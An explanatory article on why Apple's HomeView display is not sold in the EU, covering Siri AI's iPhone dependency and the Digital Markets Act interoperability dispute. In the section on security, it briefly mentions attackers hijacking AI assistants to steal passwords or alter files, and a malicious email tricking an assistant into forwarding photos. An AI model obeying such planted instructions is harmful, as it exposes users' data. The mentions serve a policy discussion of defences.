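# Why Apple's HomeView is not sold in the European Union

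## What is HomeView, and where is it sold?

Apple HomeView is a smart display, a small touchscreen with speakers, microphones and a camera, meant to sit in a kitchen or hang in a hallway. Its owners use it to play music, make video calls, control lights and locks, and ask questions aloud. Apple announced it on 13 October 2026 and began selling it on 13 November, at $299, in seven countries, none of them in the European Union. Apple says this is because Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant at the centre of the device, is unavailable on iPhones in the EU. Siri AI's absence there stems from a dispute between Apple and the European Commission over a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. The dispute had been public for four months when HomeView appeared.

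### The device

HomeView comes in two versions, both priced at $299. The tabletop model has a square 7-inch screen attached to a domed speaker base by a steel hinge that lets the screen tilt. The wall model has no base and uses the speakers in the display. MacRumors' *Apple HomeView*, a buyer's guide from the American Apple news site, lists the screen as 5.73 inches on each side and just under a centimetre thick. Both versions have to stay plugged in. The wall model ends up more expensive because it comes without a mount, cable or power adapter, and the cheapest of the three mounts that Schneider Home makes for it adds $59.95. Even $299 is high for this kind of product. Amazon's Echo Show 8 is $199.99 and Google's Nest Hub is $99.99, according to The Straits Times' *Apple brings AI-powered Siri home with US$299 HomeView hub* (2026), a Reuters report that the Singapore newspaper carried on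 the day of the announcement.

Apple wants a whole household to share one HomeView. According to Apple's press release, the device recognises up to six people by their faces and switches to each person's own home screen, with their messages, calendar and reminders. This private material appears only if the person's own iPhone or iPad is also nearby and recently unlocked. Guests and anyone else the camera does not recognise can still play music, set a timer, check the weather or turn on the lights. FaceTime, Apple's video-calling service, uses the same camera, which widens or narrows its view as people move about the room.

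HomeView is also a home hub, an always-on device that lets owners control other devices in the house while they are away. It works with accessories that support HomeKit, Apple's system, or Matter, a standard shared by many manufacturers. It can show up to nine live camera feeds on one screen, and its microphones can detect the sound of a smoke alarm and trigger an alert. Not much of this is new. Apple has had a Home app since 2016, and its HomePod speakers and Apple TV boxes already work as home hubs. Apple presents the screen and the assistant as the new features. Greg Joswiak, the company's senior vice president of worldwide marketing, described HomeView in the press release as "powered by Apple Intelligence with Siri AI at its core".

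### Siri AI, Apple Intelligence and the Digital Markets Act

Siri AI is the version of Apple's voice assistant introduced with iOS 27, the iPhone's 2026 operating system. Users can hold a conversation with it, whereas the old Siri mostly took single commands. It answers general questions, takes account of what is on the screen, and draws on the user's messages, calendar and app data, which Apple calls personal context. It can also do small tasks inside apps, such as sending an email. MacRumors likens it to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but with a narrower range, because Apple did not design it to create documents, build websites or write code. The Straits Times noted that Google helped with the upgrade.

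Siri AI runs on Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for the AI models and features it builds into its devices. Apple mentions the two together in nearly everything it publishes about HomeView. An "Apple Intelligence-enabled" iPhone is one that can run those models, which older iPhones cannot.

The assistant was unfinished when HomeView went on sale. Apple labels it a beta, which means the company is still testing it. For now it works only in English, even in the launch countries.

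The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law that puts special duties on very large digital platforms so that rivals can compete on them. One of those duties is interoperability. In June, the American technology writer Battelle (2026) wrote in *Who Should Govern Us, Apple or…The Government?* that Apple must let independent developers reach iPhone users, provided the users agree. Battelle is not neutral on the matter and thinks Apple would simply prefer to avoid the competition.

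### From June to November

Apple announced Siri AI at its annual developer conference on 8 June 2026. The same day, it said the assistant would be delayed in the EU and would not be available there when iOS 27 and its iPad counterpart came out. Apple named the DMA as the reason. In *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, on the German site ifun, Nicolas (2026) found the delay less remarkable than Apple's unusually sharp press release, which tried to establish early who was responsible. General newspapers picked up the story at once, including The Irish Times in *EU customers to miss out on Apple’s new smarter Siri* (2026).

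At that point the delay concerned software for phones and tablets that Europeans could still buy. The iPhone 18 Pro went on sale in the EU in September without Siri AI. In October, Apple withheld HomeView itself from the EU. AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with Apple means no HomeView for the EU* (2026) calls this the first time the dispute had touched Apple's hardware. That is fair if "touched" means keeping a device off the market, but an iPhone without its main new feature is arguably affected too.

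Pre-orders opened on 13 October in six countries, and in Singapore two days later, according to the German site ComputerBase, where La Rocco, in *Smart-Home-Zentrale*, set out the schedule country by country. Sales began on 13 November. The launch-day announcement, which MacDailyNews' *Apple HomeView available today* (2026) reproduces, has this list of countries:

- Australia
- Canada
- India
- New Zealand
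- Singapore
- the United Kingdom
- the United States

Some reports count eight. The eighth is South Africa, where customers order through authorised resellers.

HomeView is sold in only seven countries. Besides the EU's twenty-seven members, many other countries are missing from the list, including Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Mexico and Switzerland, where the DMA does not apply. Apple gives no reason for these other absences in its notice about the EU. The most likely reason is language. English is the main language or a common working language in all seven countries, and an English-only assistant would be hard to sell in Tokyo or São Paulo. Even without the dispute, German or Spanish buyers might well have had to wait until Siri AI supported their language.

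Language may explain part of where Apple sells HomeView, but it can't explain the exclusion of the EU as a whole, and Apple has not claimed that it does. Ireland is English-speaking and borders a launch country, yet Apple does not sell HomeView there.

### Apple's notice on the EU

Apple explains in two sentences why HomeView is not sold in the European Union. In the first, Apple states that HomeView is "not available for sale" there because "Siri AI is currently unavailable in iOS in the EU". In the second, Apple says it is "working constructively with the EU in an attempt to find a path ...". The explanation is in the last line of the announcement's section on pricing, as Constantin (2026) observed in *Apple launches $299 HomeView hub alongside new smart home range* for the technology site The Next Web, although people tend to call it a footnote. The German blogger Olma (2026) posted both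 sentences in full within hours in *Welcome Apple HomeView*.

The reason concerns iOS, the iPhone's software. Apple did not write that Siri AI cannot run on HomeView in Europe, and its press release describes an assistant built into the display that can answer general questions even for people without a recent iPhone. The two sentences do not explain why a feature missing from the phone should keep a separate device out of the shops. The answer has to do with how closely HomeView depends on the phone.

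Apple also gave no date, not even a rough one. "Currently" implies that the situation could change, and "in an attempt to" commits the company only to trying.

Apple also doesn't name the law in the October announcement, which is odd given how much it had emphasized the law in June. It says that Siri AI is unavailable in the EU and that it is in talks with "the EU" about this, but doesn't explain what is being discussed. Apple may have seen no need to repeat itself. It may also have wanted a milder tone during negotiations, which would fit its use of the word "constructively", but this is guesswork.

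Apple nowhere wrote that selling HomeView in the EU would be illegal. Its phrase "Not available for sale" is equally compatible with a legal ban and with a decision not to ship a product whose main attraction would be missing. The Commission had already rejected the idea that Siri AI itself was banned. In June its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the decision to hold it back was "Apple's and Apple's only" (Reuters, quoted in Holwerda, 2026, *Once again, Apple blatantly lies about the EU’s DMA*). He was talking about software, four months before HomeView was a public product, so his remark does not settle whether the display is banned. But it does mean that readers should not infer a ban from Apple's notice.

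Apple had not changed its position by the time HomeView reached the shops. In its text of 13 November, it again said that HomeView was not for sale in the EU and again pointed to Siri AI.

### How the first reports presented it

Most of the reporting on 13 October came out within a few hours of the announcement, and much of it kept close to Apple's wording. Charlton (2026) repeated Apple's reason in the MacRumors article *Apple HomeView Won't Be Available in the European Union* and added that there was no timeline. Mobiflip, a German technology site, published two articles. In the first, *Apple HomeView ist da*, Hesse (2026) reported that Germany would not get HomeView "for now" because Siri AI was absent from iOS in the EU, and that Apple had named no date for Germany. Hesse thought this made the product irrelevant in practice there for the time being.

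Mobiflip published its second piece, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*, twenty-two minutes later. In it, Schwuchow (2026) was less sure about "for now" and called it unclear whether HomeView would come to the EU at all. Schwuchow also treated Apple's second sentence as the real news of the day, which is understandable because Apple had said almost nothing else about the state of Siri AI in Europe. The word "constructive" at least sounded friendlier than the language of June, though a single word is weak evidence.

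Other accounts claimed more than Apple's October notice did. The Straits Times reported Apple as saying that Siri AI remains unavailable in the EU "because of EU regulations". Apple had argued this in June, but the October notice does not mention regulations. An AI-generated summary at the top of the same page referred to EU rules that "block HomeView sales", which presented a missing feature as a ban on the product. Apple's notice does not make that claim.

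Constantin used similar language about the assistant, writing that EU regulators had "blocked" Siri AI on the iPhone and iPad since June. The wording in the body of the article is more careful, stating that, by Apple's account, the regulators had rejected every proposal the company made. Rejecting a company's proposals for complying with a law is different from forbidding its product, even if customers can't get the product in either case. The two sides disagree about which of these happened.

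*Apple startet HomeView, aber nicht in Europa* (Chris, 2026), on ifun, and ComputerBase's summary both describe HomeView as launching "but not in Europe". This is a small error, since the United Kingdom is in Europe and was on the list of launch countries from the first day. The distinction matters because Apple sells HomeView in Belfast but not in Dublin, which is a clue to why it isn't sold in the EU.

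A few writers asked whose choice the exclusion was. La Rocco inferred that Apple seems to see no sense in the product without Siri AI, which would make the exclusion a commercial judgement. Olma first approved of the exclusion, arguing that no HomeView is better than one missing half its functions. Later in the post, Olma was more critical and wrote that the outcome was "by design", because Apple had chosen a software architecture that amounts to a sales ban on its own hardware.

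## Why does HomeView need Siri AI on the iPhone?

HomeView can answer some questions by itself, such as how high Mont Blanc is. To answer others, such as when its owner has a dentist's appointment, it has to search a suitable iPhone or iPad nearby. That search requires Siri AI on the phone, and iPhones in the EU don't have it.

HomeView depends only partly on Siri AI on the iPhone. Much of it could work in the European Union without Siri AI, which raises the question of whether Apple could have sold a reduced version there.

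### What works with and without a phone

HomeView contains Apple's A18 chip and runs Apple Intelligence itself, according to MacRumors' *HomeView Needs an iPhone or iPad for Some AI Features* (2026). Apple says people without a recent iPhone get natural conversation, better music suggestions and general answers. The assistant can also answer questions about what is on the display. Usage limits may apply, according to Apple's product page.

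Thesis9's *Why Can’t You Buy Apple HomeView in the EU?* (2026), an explainer from a British news site, reports that HomeView's setup and multi-user support both require a compatible iPhone or iPad. A household with only Android phones presumably could not set it up.

After setup, HomeView shows personal content only when its owner's iPhone or iPad is nearby. Apple doesn't mention Apple Intelligence in this rule, so an older iPhone seems to be enough to show a calendar on the display.

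To answer questions about the calendar, Siri needs a paired iPhone or iPad that can run Apple Intelligence, according to MacRumors. The device must have the latest software, Siri AI switched on and a supported language selected. BGR's *Every Apple Device Compatible With Siri AI*, a list from June, includes the iPhone 15 Pro and all the iPhone 16 and 17 models, but not the ordinary iPhone 15. Siri AI also needs one of these newer phones to carry out tasks across a person's apps. Owners can use the phone to change how fast and how expressively Siri speaks, and the changes also apply on HomeView.

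In the EU, the obstacle is that HomeView requires Siri AI to be switched on. Someone in Berlin with an iPhone 18 Pro has a powerful enough phone and up-to-date software but no Siri AI to switch on, and buying a newer model would not help.

The last column of this table is an inference from Apple's conditions, because nobody has been able to buy HomeView in the EU and try it with official support.

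| Function | What it needs | With an EU iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Setup and adding household members | A compatible iPhone or iPad | Should work |
| Music, timers, lights | HomeView, once set up | Should work |
| General questions and conversation | Siri AI on HomeView itself | Only if Apple enabled it on the display |
| Own messages and calendar on the screen | The person's iPhone or iPad, nearby and recently unlocked | Probably works |
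| Spoken questions about personal data | A paired iPhone or iPad with Siri AI switched on | Does not work |
| Actions across a person's apps | A paired iPhone or iPad with Siri AI switched on | Does not work |

### A question about tomorrow

Suppose a woman in Toronto asks HomeView what she has scheduled for tomorrow. Her iPhone 17 is in her pocket and paired with the display, and she uses Siri AI on the phone in English.

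When a user asks a question, HomeView's microphones pick it up and its camera matches the user's face to a member of the household. The user's recently unlocked iPhone is a second sign of who is asking, which is useful because children and guests also use the device.

The question is about her own data, so the search covers what is on her iPhone. Jason Snell, who runs the Apple site Six Colors, wrote on the day of the announcement that, according to Apple, a personal query searches everything on the iPhone or iPad, including apps that HomeView doesn't have (quoted in Reece, 2026). It could find the dentist appointment in her calendar, a dinner she agreed to by text message, and a train booking in the railway's app. Snell believed that HomeView can query an app like the railway's but cannot run it, so she would have to pick up the phone to change her seat.

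HomeView then gives her the answer in the kitchen. She can return to the conversation later in the Siri app on her phone, because Apple syncs the history between her devices through iCloud. Reece found the arrangement better than expected but wondered whether it would be fast enough.

If she were in Dublin with the same iPhone in her pocket and an imported HomeView, the camera could still recognise her, but she would get no useful answer to the question about tomorrow because the phone would not have Siri AI. She might still be able to read her calendar on the display. She would not find any conversations in the Siri app on her iPhone either, since Apple's 8 June statement, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), lists that app among the features the company is holding back.

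Thesis9 points out that Apple lists Siri AI on HomeView only for certain English-speaking countries. Even the question about Mont Blanc might therefore fail in Dublin. Thesis9 advises people in the EU not to import a HomeView, because its main features may not work and it is unclear whether Apple would honour the warranty.

### Footnote 10

Some readers understood the announcement to mean that HomeView needs Siri AI to work at all. Olma wrote on iPhoneBlog.de that Apple's home hub does not function without Apple Intelligence and Siri AI, and added that this made sense. The post cites footnote 10 of Apple's press release and links to it through Daring Fireball, an American blog about Apple, but doesn't quote the footnote. MacRumors took a much narrower requirement from the same announcement, which applies only to requests that involve personal context.

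If Olma's claim refers to Siri AI on the phone, it is hard to reconcile with the body of the release. Apple wrote there that "even users without an Apple Intelligence-enabled iPhone or iPad will benefit" from the assistant's general knowledge and conversation. For such a user, like someone in Manchester with an ordinary iPhone 15, HomeView can't search their messages, but it can explain how to poach an egg and find a song.

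The claim is more plausible if it refers to Siri AI on HomeView itself. The person in Manchester is still using Siri AI when asking about the egg, because it runs on the display rather than the phone. Apple doesn't advertise a HomeView with the older Siri, so without Siri AI the device would have no assistant. Much of the apparent conflict arises because Apple uses the same name for software on both devices.

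The narrower requirement is the better guide for EU buyers because it is consistent with the rest of the release and with Apple's notice, which mentions only iOS. On this reading, they would lose the assistant's personal features but could in principle keep its general ones.

### Could Apple sell a reduced version?

In a sense, Apple already sells HomeView without personal context, because a buyer in Manchester with an iPhone 15 pays full price and doesn't get it. An EU buyer with any iPhone would be in much the same position, but couldn't get the missing features by buying a newer phone, as the Manchester buyer can.

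This version depends on Apple enabling Siri AI on the display in the EU. Apple has done this for the Mac and the Vision Pro headset, telling EU users in June that they would get Siri AI on both but not on their iPhones. The disputed DMA duties apply to software on the iPhone and iPad, but not on the Mac. Apple's notice doesn't address the legal question of whether HomeView could be treated like a Mac.

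Apple could also fit HomeView with the older Siri, which can set a timer or turn off the lights. This would probably take more work, because engineers would have to put the old assistant into a product made for the new one, then replace it if the dispute ended. A company of Apple's size could do this, but it would be odd to do it for one region.

So the claim that HomeView technically could not be sold in the EU is too strong. Olma's stronger argument for withholding it is that a reduced version would not be worth selling.

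The reviews from November lend this some support, because even the complete product got a mixed reception. *I tested the Apple HomeView for a week*, in Tom's Guide, praised the sound and the way HomeView works with an iPhone, but found that Siri was not as good as Amazon's assistant, Alexa+, and that Amazon's displays could do more. A European version would lose part of that iPhone integration and have an even weaker assistant, at a price about $100 above the Echo Show 8. *Apple HomeView smart home hub review* (Horaczek, 2026) was warmer and called HomeView an easy addition for people already committed to Apple's products, but it also described the device as "a dedicated home for the recently revamped Siri", which would not fit a version with the old Siri.

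Four days after the announcement, Gruber (2026), who writes Daring Fireball, doubted that anyone in a family would use HomeView for more than music and podcasts, when they all have phones. Gruber asked why people who mainly want music wouldn't buy a HomePod, Apple's speaker without a screen. This is a problem for a reduced HomeView, which would be even closer to a HomePod with a small display. But if Gruber is right about how families would use HomeView, most of that use doesn't need Siri AI on the phone, and European buyers would miss less than Apple's notice implies.

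Some people would also want the hardware alone. A household with Apple-compatible locks and cameras might want a hallway panel to control them and not care whether it can read the household's messages. Nobody outside Apple knows how many such households the EU has, or whether they would pay $299.

### Is the dependency Apple's own choice?

The technical evidence mostly supports Olma's charge that Apple's own software architecture keeps HomeView out of the EU. HomeView has the same A18 chip as the iPhone 16, which runs Siri AI. The Mac is stronger evidence, because Apple offers Siri AI on Macs in the EU but not on iPhones. Apple therefore knows how to make a device that runs the assistant without a phone, although HomeView's memory or storage may limit what it can do.

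Relying on the iPhone is still a reasonable way to build a shared device, because it leaves each person's data on their own phone. A Mac usually belongs to one person, who logs in, but HomeView stands in the kitchen and serves up to six people. An independent version would need its own access to the messages and app data of all of them. Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, made the same connection in Apple's release, where he described drawing on personal context from the iPhone while keeping everyone's information private.

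Olma is right that the design was Apple's choice, even if Apple had a good reason for it. Nothing in the announcement supports the further claim that Apple chose it to put pressure on the EU. Companies usually settle how a new device will work long before they announce it, and Apple is also giving up sales in twenty-seven countries.

### The Apple Watch

The Apple Watch has a similar dependency, but Apple treated it differently. In June Apple said that Siri AI on the watch "requires a paired iPhone with Siri AI", so EU users would not get it there either. According to Apple's support page on system requirements, some features also need the iPhone nearby, and Siri AI needs up to 1.5 gigabytes of storage on the watch, compared with up to 8 or 14 on a phone, depending on the model. The difference suggests that most of the software that runs Siri AI is on the phone.

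The watch depends on the iPhone more than HomeView does. Without a suitable iPhone, the watch has no Siri AI, whereas HomeView keeps the general half of it. Yet Apple sells the watch in the EU without Siri AI and does not sell HomeView there.

The lack of Siri AI on the iPhone therefore does not by itself keep a device off the market. Apple is more likely withholding HomeView because so much of its appeal depends on the assistant. People have bought Apple Watches for years to track their runs and read notifications, and they can still do both. HomeView has no existing owners in Europe, and Apple introduced it as a device with Siri AI "at its core". The decision looks like a commercial judgement about a weakened product, as La Rocco inferred at ComputerBase, although the dispute over the iPhone caused the weakness.

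### English first

Language might have delayed HomeView in most EU countries even without the dispute, though this is an inference. Siri AI started in English only, but Apple has since added languages on its other devices. *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a notice from late October in which Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. Apple promised Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year, none of them an official EU language. With English, Siri AI supports four of the EU's twenty-four official languages. German is not one of them, according to *Siri AI* (Nicolas, 2026) on the German site ifun.

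When HomeView went on sale in November, it still supported fewer languages than the iPhone. A German household could in principle have used it in English. But Apple requires owners to set the device and Siri to the same language, so the members of that household would probably have had to switch their iPhones to English too. Some people in Amsterdam or Stockholm might not mind, but that is a lot to ask of a family that wants help with a shopping list.

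Apple sells HomeView in Canada, where millions of people speak French at home, even though its assistant works only in English. Apple could have launched it on the same terms in Ireland and Malta, where English is an official language. France, Spain and Portugal would be natural candidates once HomeView supports the languages that the iPhone already does. Buyers in Germany, Italy and Poland would probably have to wait longer, because Apple would need to add their languages as well as settle its dispute with the Commission.

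## Which EU rules apply to Siri AI?

Apple's dispute with the Commission is about Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act, which requires Apple to let other companies use, free of charge, the same iPhone functions that its own products and services use. It applies to Siri AI because the assistant runs on iOS, which the Commission has made subject to the Act.

### How the iPhone came under the law

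Under Article 3 of the *Digital Markets Act* (2022), the European Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, runs a service that businesses need to reach their customers, and holds a lasting position or soon will.

The law presumes that a company meets all of these conditions if it and its service are large enough. The company must have an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and must offer the same service in at least three member states. The service must have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. A company that meets these thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, though it may argue that it is an exception. The Commission can also designate a company that doesn't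 meet them, after an investigation.

Each designation lists the company's core platform services. The duties apply only to those services and start six months after a service is listed.

Apple notified the Commission of four services in July 2023: the App Store, iOS, the Safari browser and iMessage. It argued that iMessage should not be included, and the Commission eventually left it out. The Commission designated the other three on 5 September 2023, and Apple's duties began on 7 March 2024, according to the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2026). The Commission later added iPadOS, the iPad's operating system, and its September 2024 notice, reprinted by the Apple news site iClarified, describes both iOS and iPadOS as designated.

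Siri was not on the 2023 list. It could have been a candidate, since virtual assistants are one of the ten kinds of core platform service. The law defines them as software that handles spoken or written requests and then opens other services or controls connected devices, which fits Siri AI well. But the Commission can apply Article 6(7) to Siri without designating it, because Siri AI is an Apple service that uses functions iOS controls.

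### What Article 6(7) requires

Apple must give providers of services and hardware "effective interoperability" with the same features that are available to its own services and hardware. For example, if Siri AI can find a restaurant's address in someone's messages and then order a taxi in another company's app, OpenAI or Anthropic could ask Apple to let their assistants do the same. "Effective" presumably rules out access that is too slow or awkward to use.

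Apple's obligation to rivals therefore depends on the access it gives its own services. If no Apple service on an EU iPhone can search a person's messages and act on them in other apps, Apple does not have to give rivals that access. Keeping Siri AI off the phone thus relieves Apple of having to open the functions that only Siri AI would use.

The law has no grace period for new features. The six-month compliance period began when iOS was listed and ended long ago, so the duty would apply from the day Siri AI launched. Apple complained in its June statement that it would have to give rivals access "as soon as Siri AI is made available", which is a fair description of the law's timing.

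Commission spokesman Regnier was also right that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products" (Newsday, 2026). Apple may launch Siri AI whenever it likes, but it would then have a duty that it doesn't want to take on in the form the Commission expects.

Article 13 forbids gatekeepers from undermining compliance by commercial, technical or any other means. A lawyer might argue that Apple breaks this rule if it withholds the assistant to avoid sharing it, but that would stretch the article's meaning. Regnier called the delay Apple's own decision and did not make that argument.

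### How much room is there for security?

Article 6(7) lets Apple take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to keep interoperability from compromising the integrity of its operating system, assistant, hardware or software features, but Apple must justify those measures.

The law does not define integrity. In ordinary use, it means that the system keeps working as designed and that nobody has tampered with it. This is narrower than security or privacy. For example, if a malicious email tricked an assistant into forwarding someone's photos to a stranger, the phone might still be working as designed.

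Two other DMA provisions have broader wording than Article 6(7). Article 6(4), on outside apps and app stores, also allows settings that help users protect their security. Article 7(9), on messaging services, covers "integrity, security and privacy". The difference suggests that lawmakers left "security" and "privacy" out of Article 6(7) on purpose.

The Commission took this view in a 2025 decision on Apple, concluding that lawmakers had considered cyber security and data protection as justifications and rejected them in favour of "integrity only", according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis that quotes the decision. The Commission added that Apple could not restrict other companies merely because they are not Apple and Apple doesn't trust them, since nobody else can check that judgement.

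Commission official Wezembeek sounded more accommodating in June 2026. The regulatory news service MLex reported that she called the security objections a "non-argument" because the DMA already lets gatekeepers take the steps needed to protect systems and users. Protecting users is a broader aim than the one the Commission had accepted in 2025.

Apple says the regulators would make it open the iPhone "without the essential protections necessary to keep users and their data safe", and calls this an extreme interpretation of the law. It points to research in which attackers hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and alter files.

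Apple's criticism of the Commission's 2025 reasoning has some merit, because that reasoning left little room for the dangers particular to AI assistants. Its criticism of the law is weaker. An assistant that outsiders can trick into changing account settings arguably threatens the integrity of the phone, and no court has ruled on how broadly to interpret "integrity". The law also covers privacy, because Article 8(1) requires Apple's compliance measures to respect EU data protection and cyber security law.

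### Orders, exceptions and fines

Article 6(7) is general enough to leave room for dispute, so Article 8 lets the Commission specify what a particular gatekeeper must do. In such a specification proceeding, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings within three months and decide within six months of opening it. It must also publish a summary so that outsiders can comment. A gatekeeper can ask for a similar review of its own plans, but the Commission may decline.

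There are two ways out of a duty, and both are narrow:

- **Suspension (Article 9).** The gatekeeper has to show that compliance would endanger the economic viability of its EU business, because of exceptional circumstances beyond its control. The Commission reviews any suspension every year.
- **Exemption (Article 10).** The only permitted grounds are public health and public security.

Article 10 allows exemptions, although Regnier told reporters in June that the Commission grants none and compared it to a police officer enforcing a speed limit, according to AP (2026). But Apple's case fits neither Article 9 nor Article 10 well. Apple could hardly claim that rival assistants would ruin its European business, and lawyers don't usually count the privacy of individual iPhone owners as public security.

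If a gatekeeper breaks Article 6(7) or ignores a specification decision, Article 30 allows a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum rises to 20% if the Commission found the same or a similar breach for the same core platform service in the previous eight years. The Commission can also impose daily penalties under Article 31 of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. After three non-compliance decisions within eight years, the Commission can investigate systematic non-compliance and impose structural remedies, such as a temporary ban on certain acquisitions.

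Apple's turnover runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, so 10% would be tens of billions. These are maximums, and the Commission has to weigh how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Still, they help explain why Apple would avoid the risk by holding Siri AI back from the iPhone rather than launch it and argue about it afterwards.

### The rule at work on watches and headphones

The Commission first used Article 8 against Apple over accessories. It opened proceedings in September 2024, received 63 comments from outsiders on its draft, and adopted two decisions on 19 March 2025.

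The first covers nine iOS features for connected devices. For example, an Apple Watch could show iPhone notifications with pictures and let its wearer reply, but other companies' watches could not. AirPods paired with an iPhone when someone held them near it, while rival headphones needed a separate app. According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025), Apple has to open these functions to other makers, along with background activity, automatic audio switching, fast direct Wi-Fi links, file transfers, media casting, contactless data exchange and the iPhone's saved Wi-Fi networks. The other makers' versions have to work as well as Apple's own, without extra steps for the user. When Apple improves a feature for itself, it has to share the improvement.

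According to the summary, the Commission reads the duty in Article 6(7) as covering every feature that a gatekeeper's operating system controls, not just the nine it chose to spell out. The Commission did not examine whether Apple had broken the law, and the decision carried no fine.

Apple's deadline for the full notification feature was 1 June 2026, according to iClarified's *EU Orders Apple to Open Nine iOS Connectivity Features for Interoperability* (2025). Apple met it in May with iOS 26.5. MacRumors' *EU iPhone Users Get AirPods-Like Pairing and Notification Forwarding for Third-Party Wearables* reports that earbuds from other makers can now pair with one tap, and that other makers' watches can show notifications that the wearer can answer. The watches can also show Live Activities, which are running updates from iPhone apps on things like a football score or a delivery.

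Apple attached conditions to the features it opened under Article 6(7). They work only for iPhone users in the EU whose Apple account is set to an EU country. Notifications can go to only one device at a time, so someone who sends them to a Garmin watch stops getting them on an Apple Watch. Accessory makers may not use the forwarded information for advertising, profiling or training AI models. To use the pairing feature, they must join Apple's developer programme as an organisation, sign an extra agreement and certify their own products, according to Apple's *Proximity-triggered pairing in the European Union*.

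The second decision was about how Apple handles requests from developers who want access to other iPhone and iPad functions. The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) cites a count from March by the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which found that none of 56 formal requests had led Apple to build a new solution. FSFE campaigns for users' control over their devices and has sided with the Commission against Apple in court. If its count is right, though, rivals have got much more from the Commission's direct orders than from asking Apple themselves, so a company that wanted Siri AI's functions for its own assistant would have reason to hope for an order.

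### Apple's challenge in court

Apple has also challenged Article 6(7) itself before the EU's General Court, arguing that the duty is disproportionate and violates fundamental rights, above all the right to property. The court dismissed the case on 8 July 2026, together with Apple's other complaints about its designation.

The judges did not decide whether Article 6(7) is lawful. In its challenge to the 2023 designation, Apple had argued that the article was unlawful, but the judges held that this argument did not belong in that case, because the designation rests on Article 3 and only determines which companies and services the law covers. They noted that Apple could make the same argument against a decision that applies Article 6(7), such as a specification decision. Apple had two months and ten days to appeal on points of law, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press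 release on the judgment, *Digital services* (2026).

Apple had already brought cases of the right kind when it challenged both of the March specification decisions in 2025. It argued that the Commission had exceeded its powers and breached the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025). FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026) listed a challenge to the specifications as still open in late July. Crofts (2026), in *EU’s gatekeeper law survives ‘illegality’ attack; Apple will get another swing*, therefore expected the argument to return soon.

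The judgment therefore only partly helps the Commission. It keeps iOS on the list and Article 6(7) in force, but does not settle the question that matters most for Siri AI. If Apple won on that question in one of the later cases, the dispute would lose much of its legal basis.

### What the Commission ordered Google to do

The 2025 decisions were about watches and headphones, and reading someone's messages is more sensitive than pairing earbuds. The closer precedent is the specification proceeding the Commission opened on 27 January 2026 on how Google must open Android, its phone operating system, to assistants that compete with its own Gemini.

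Apple was not a party, but when the Commission published draft measures in April, it submitted 38 pages of objections and used them to present its own security model for AI, according to heise's *Dispute over EU AI orders*. Reuters' *Apple criticises EU measures to help AI rivals access Google services* (2026) reported that Apple, like Google, warned of risks to privacy, security and safety. By contrast, *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, calls the draft well targeted because it deals with the points of access an assistant needs to work properly on a phone.

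The Commission adopted the final decision on 16 July, eight days after Apple's defeat in court. It covers eleven Android features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts into four groups. Rival assistants must be able to start when the user calls them, learn what the user is doing, act in apps and in the phone's settings, and use enough of the phone's computing power to work well. Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of these changes, and another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

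The final version gives Google more control than the draft did. For the five most sensitive features, Google may refuse assistants that don't meet standards of privacy, security and integrity. Google and independent certifiers will check the assistants, and each application must get an answer within four weeks. Users must also consent to the access.

Wolters Kluwer's analysis finds this hard to reconcile with the 2025 decision on Apple, in which the Commission wrote that the choice of who benefits "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". It suggests that the Commission either thinks Google can do the screening without adding friction or has come to see AI agents as riskier than headphones. The analysis prefers the second explanation, which reports of hijacked assistants make more plausible.

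Apple's harshest description of the Commission's position dates from 8 June, more than five weeks before the Android decision. Whatever officials had told Apple in private by then, they later accepted in public that a gatekeeper may screen assistants before letting them read personal data or act in apps. The decision binds only Google, but it would be odd for the Commission to refuse Apple the same safeguard.

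Google has more than a year to build the access, and the measures do not require it to switch Gemini off in the meantime. Apple asked for a seemingly similar arrangement, with 18 months to open the iPhone while Siri AI was already on sale. The legal difference is that the Commission set Google's deadlines itself, in a binding decision with detailed measures. In practice, people in Europe can use Gemini but not Siri AI on the iPhone.

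Google also objects to the decision and asked the General Court on 28 September to annul it in whole or in part, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

### What could a rival ask of Apple?

The Android decision is a fair guide to what Article 6(7) would mean for Siri AI. The table matches some of Siri AI's iPhone functions with the nearest Android feature. The middle column is an inference, since the Commission has not published a similar decision on Siri AI.

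| What Siri AI does | What a rival could ask Apple for | Nearest Android feature | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches messages, calendar and app data | The same search, if the user agrees | Central access to app data on the phone | Yes |
| Takes account of what is on the screen | The same view of the screen | Context-aware intelligence | Yes |
| Sends an email or does small tasks in apps | The same actions in the same apps | Structured on-device integration | Yes |
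| Answers questions about what the camera sees | Live camera input on the same terms | Ambient data | No |
| Starts when the user says its name | A wake word of its own | Always-on hotword detection | No |

The text entitles rivals only to what Apple's own services have. Apple describes the duty more broadly, as giving any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device" and the power to act without the user's continuing control. Google, for example, must open screen automation to rivals because Gemini can use it. This function lets an assistant work through an app in the background as if it were tapping the buttons itself. Apple would owe its rivals the same function only if Siri AI or another Apple service had it. And if Siri AI has to ask the user before it sends a message, Apple could presumably make other assistants ask too.

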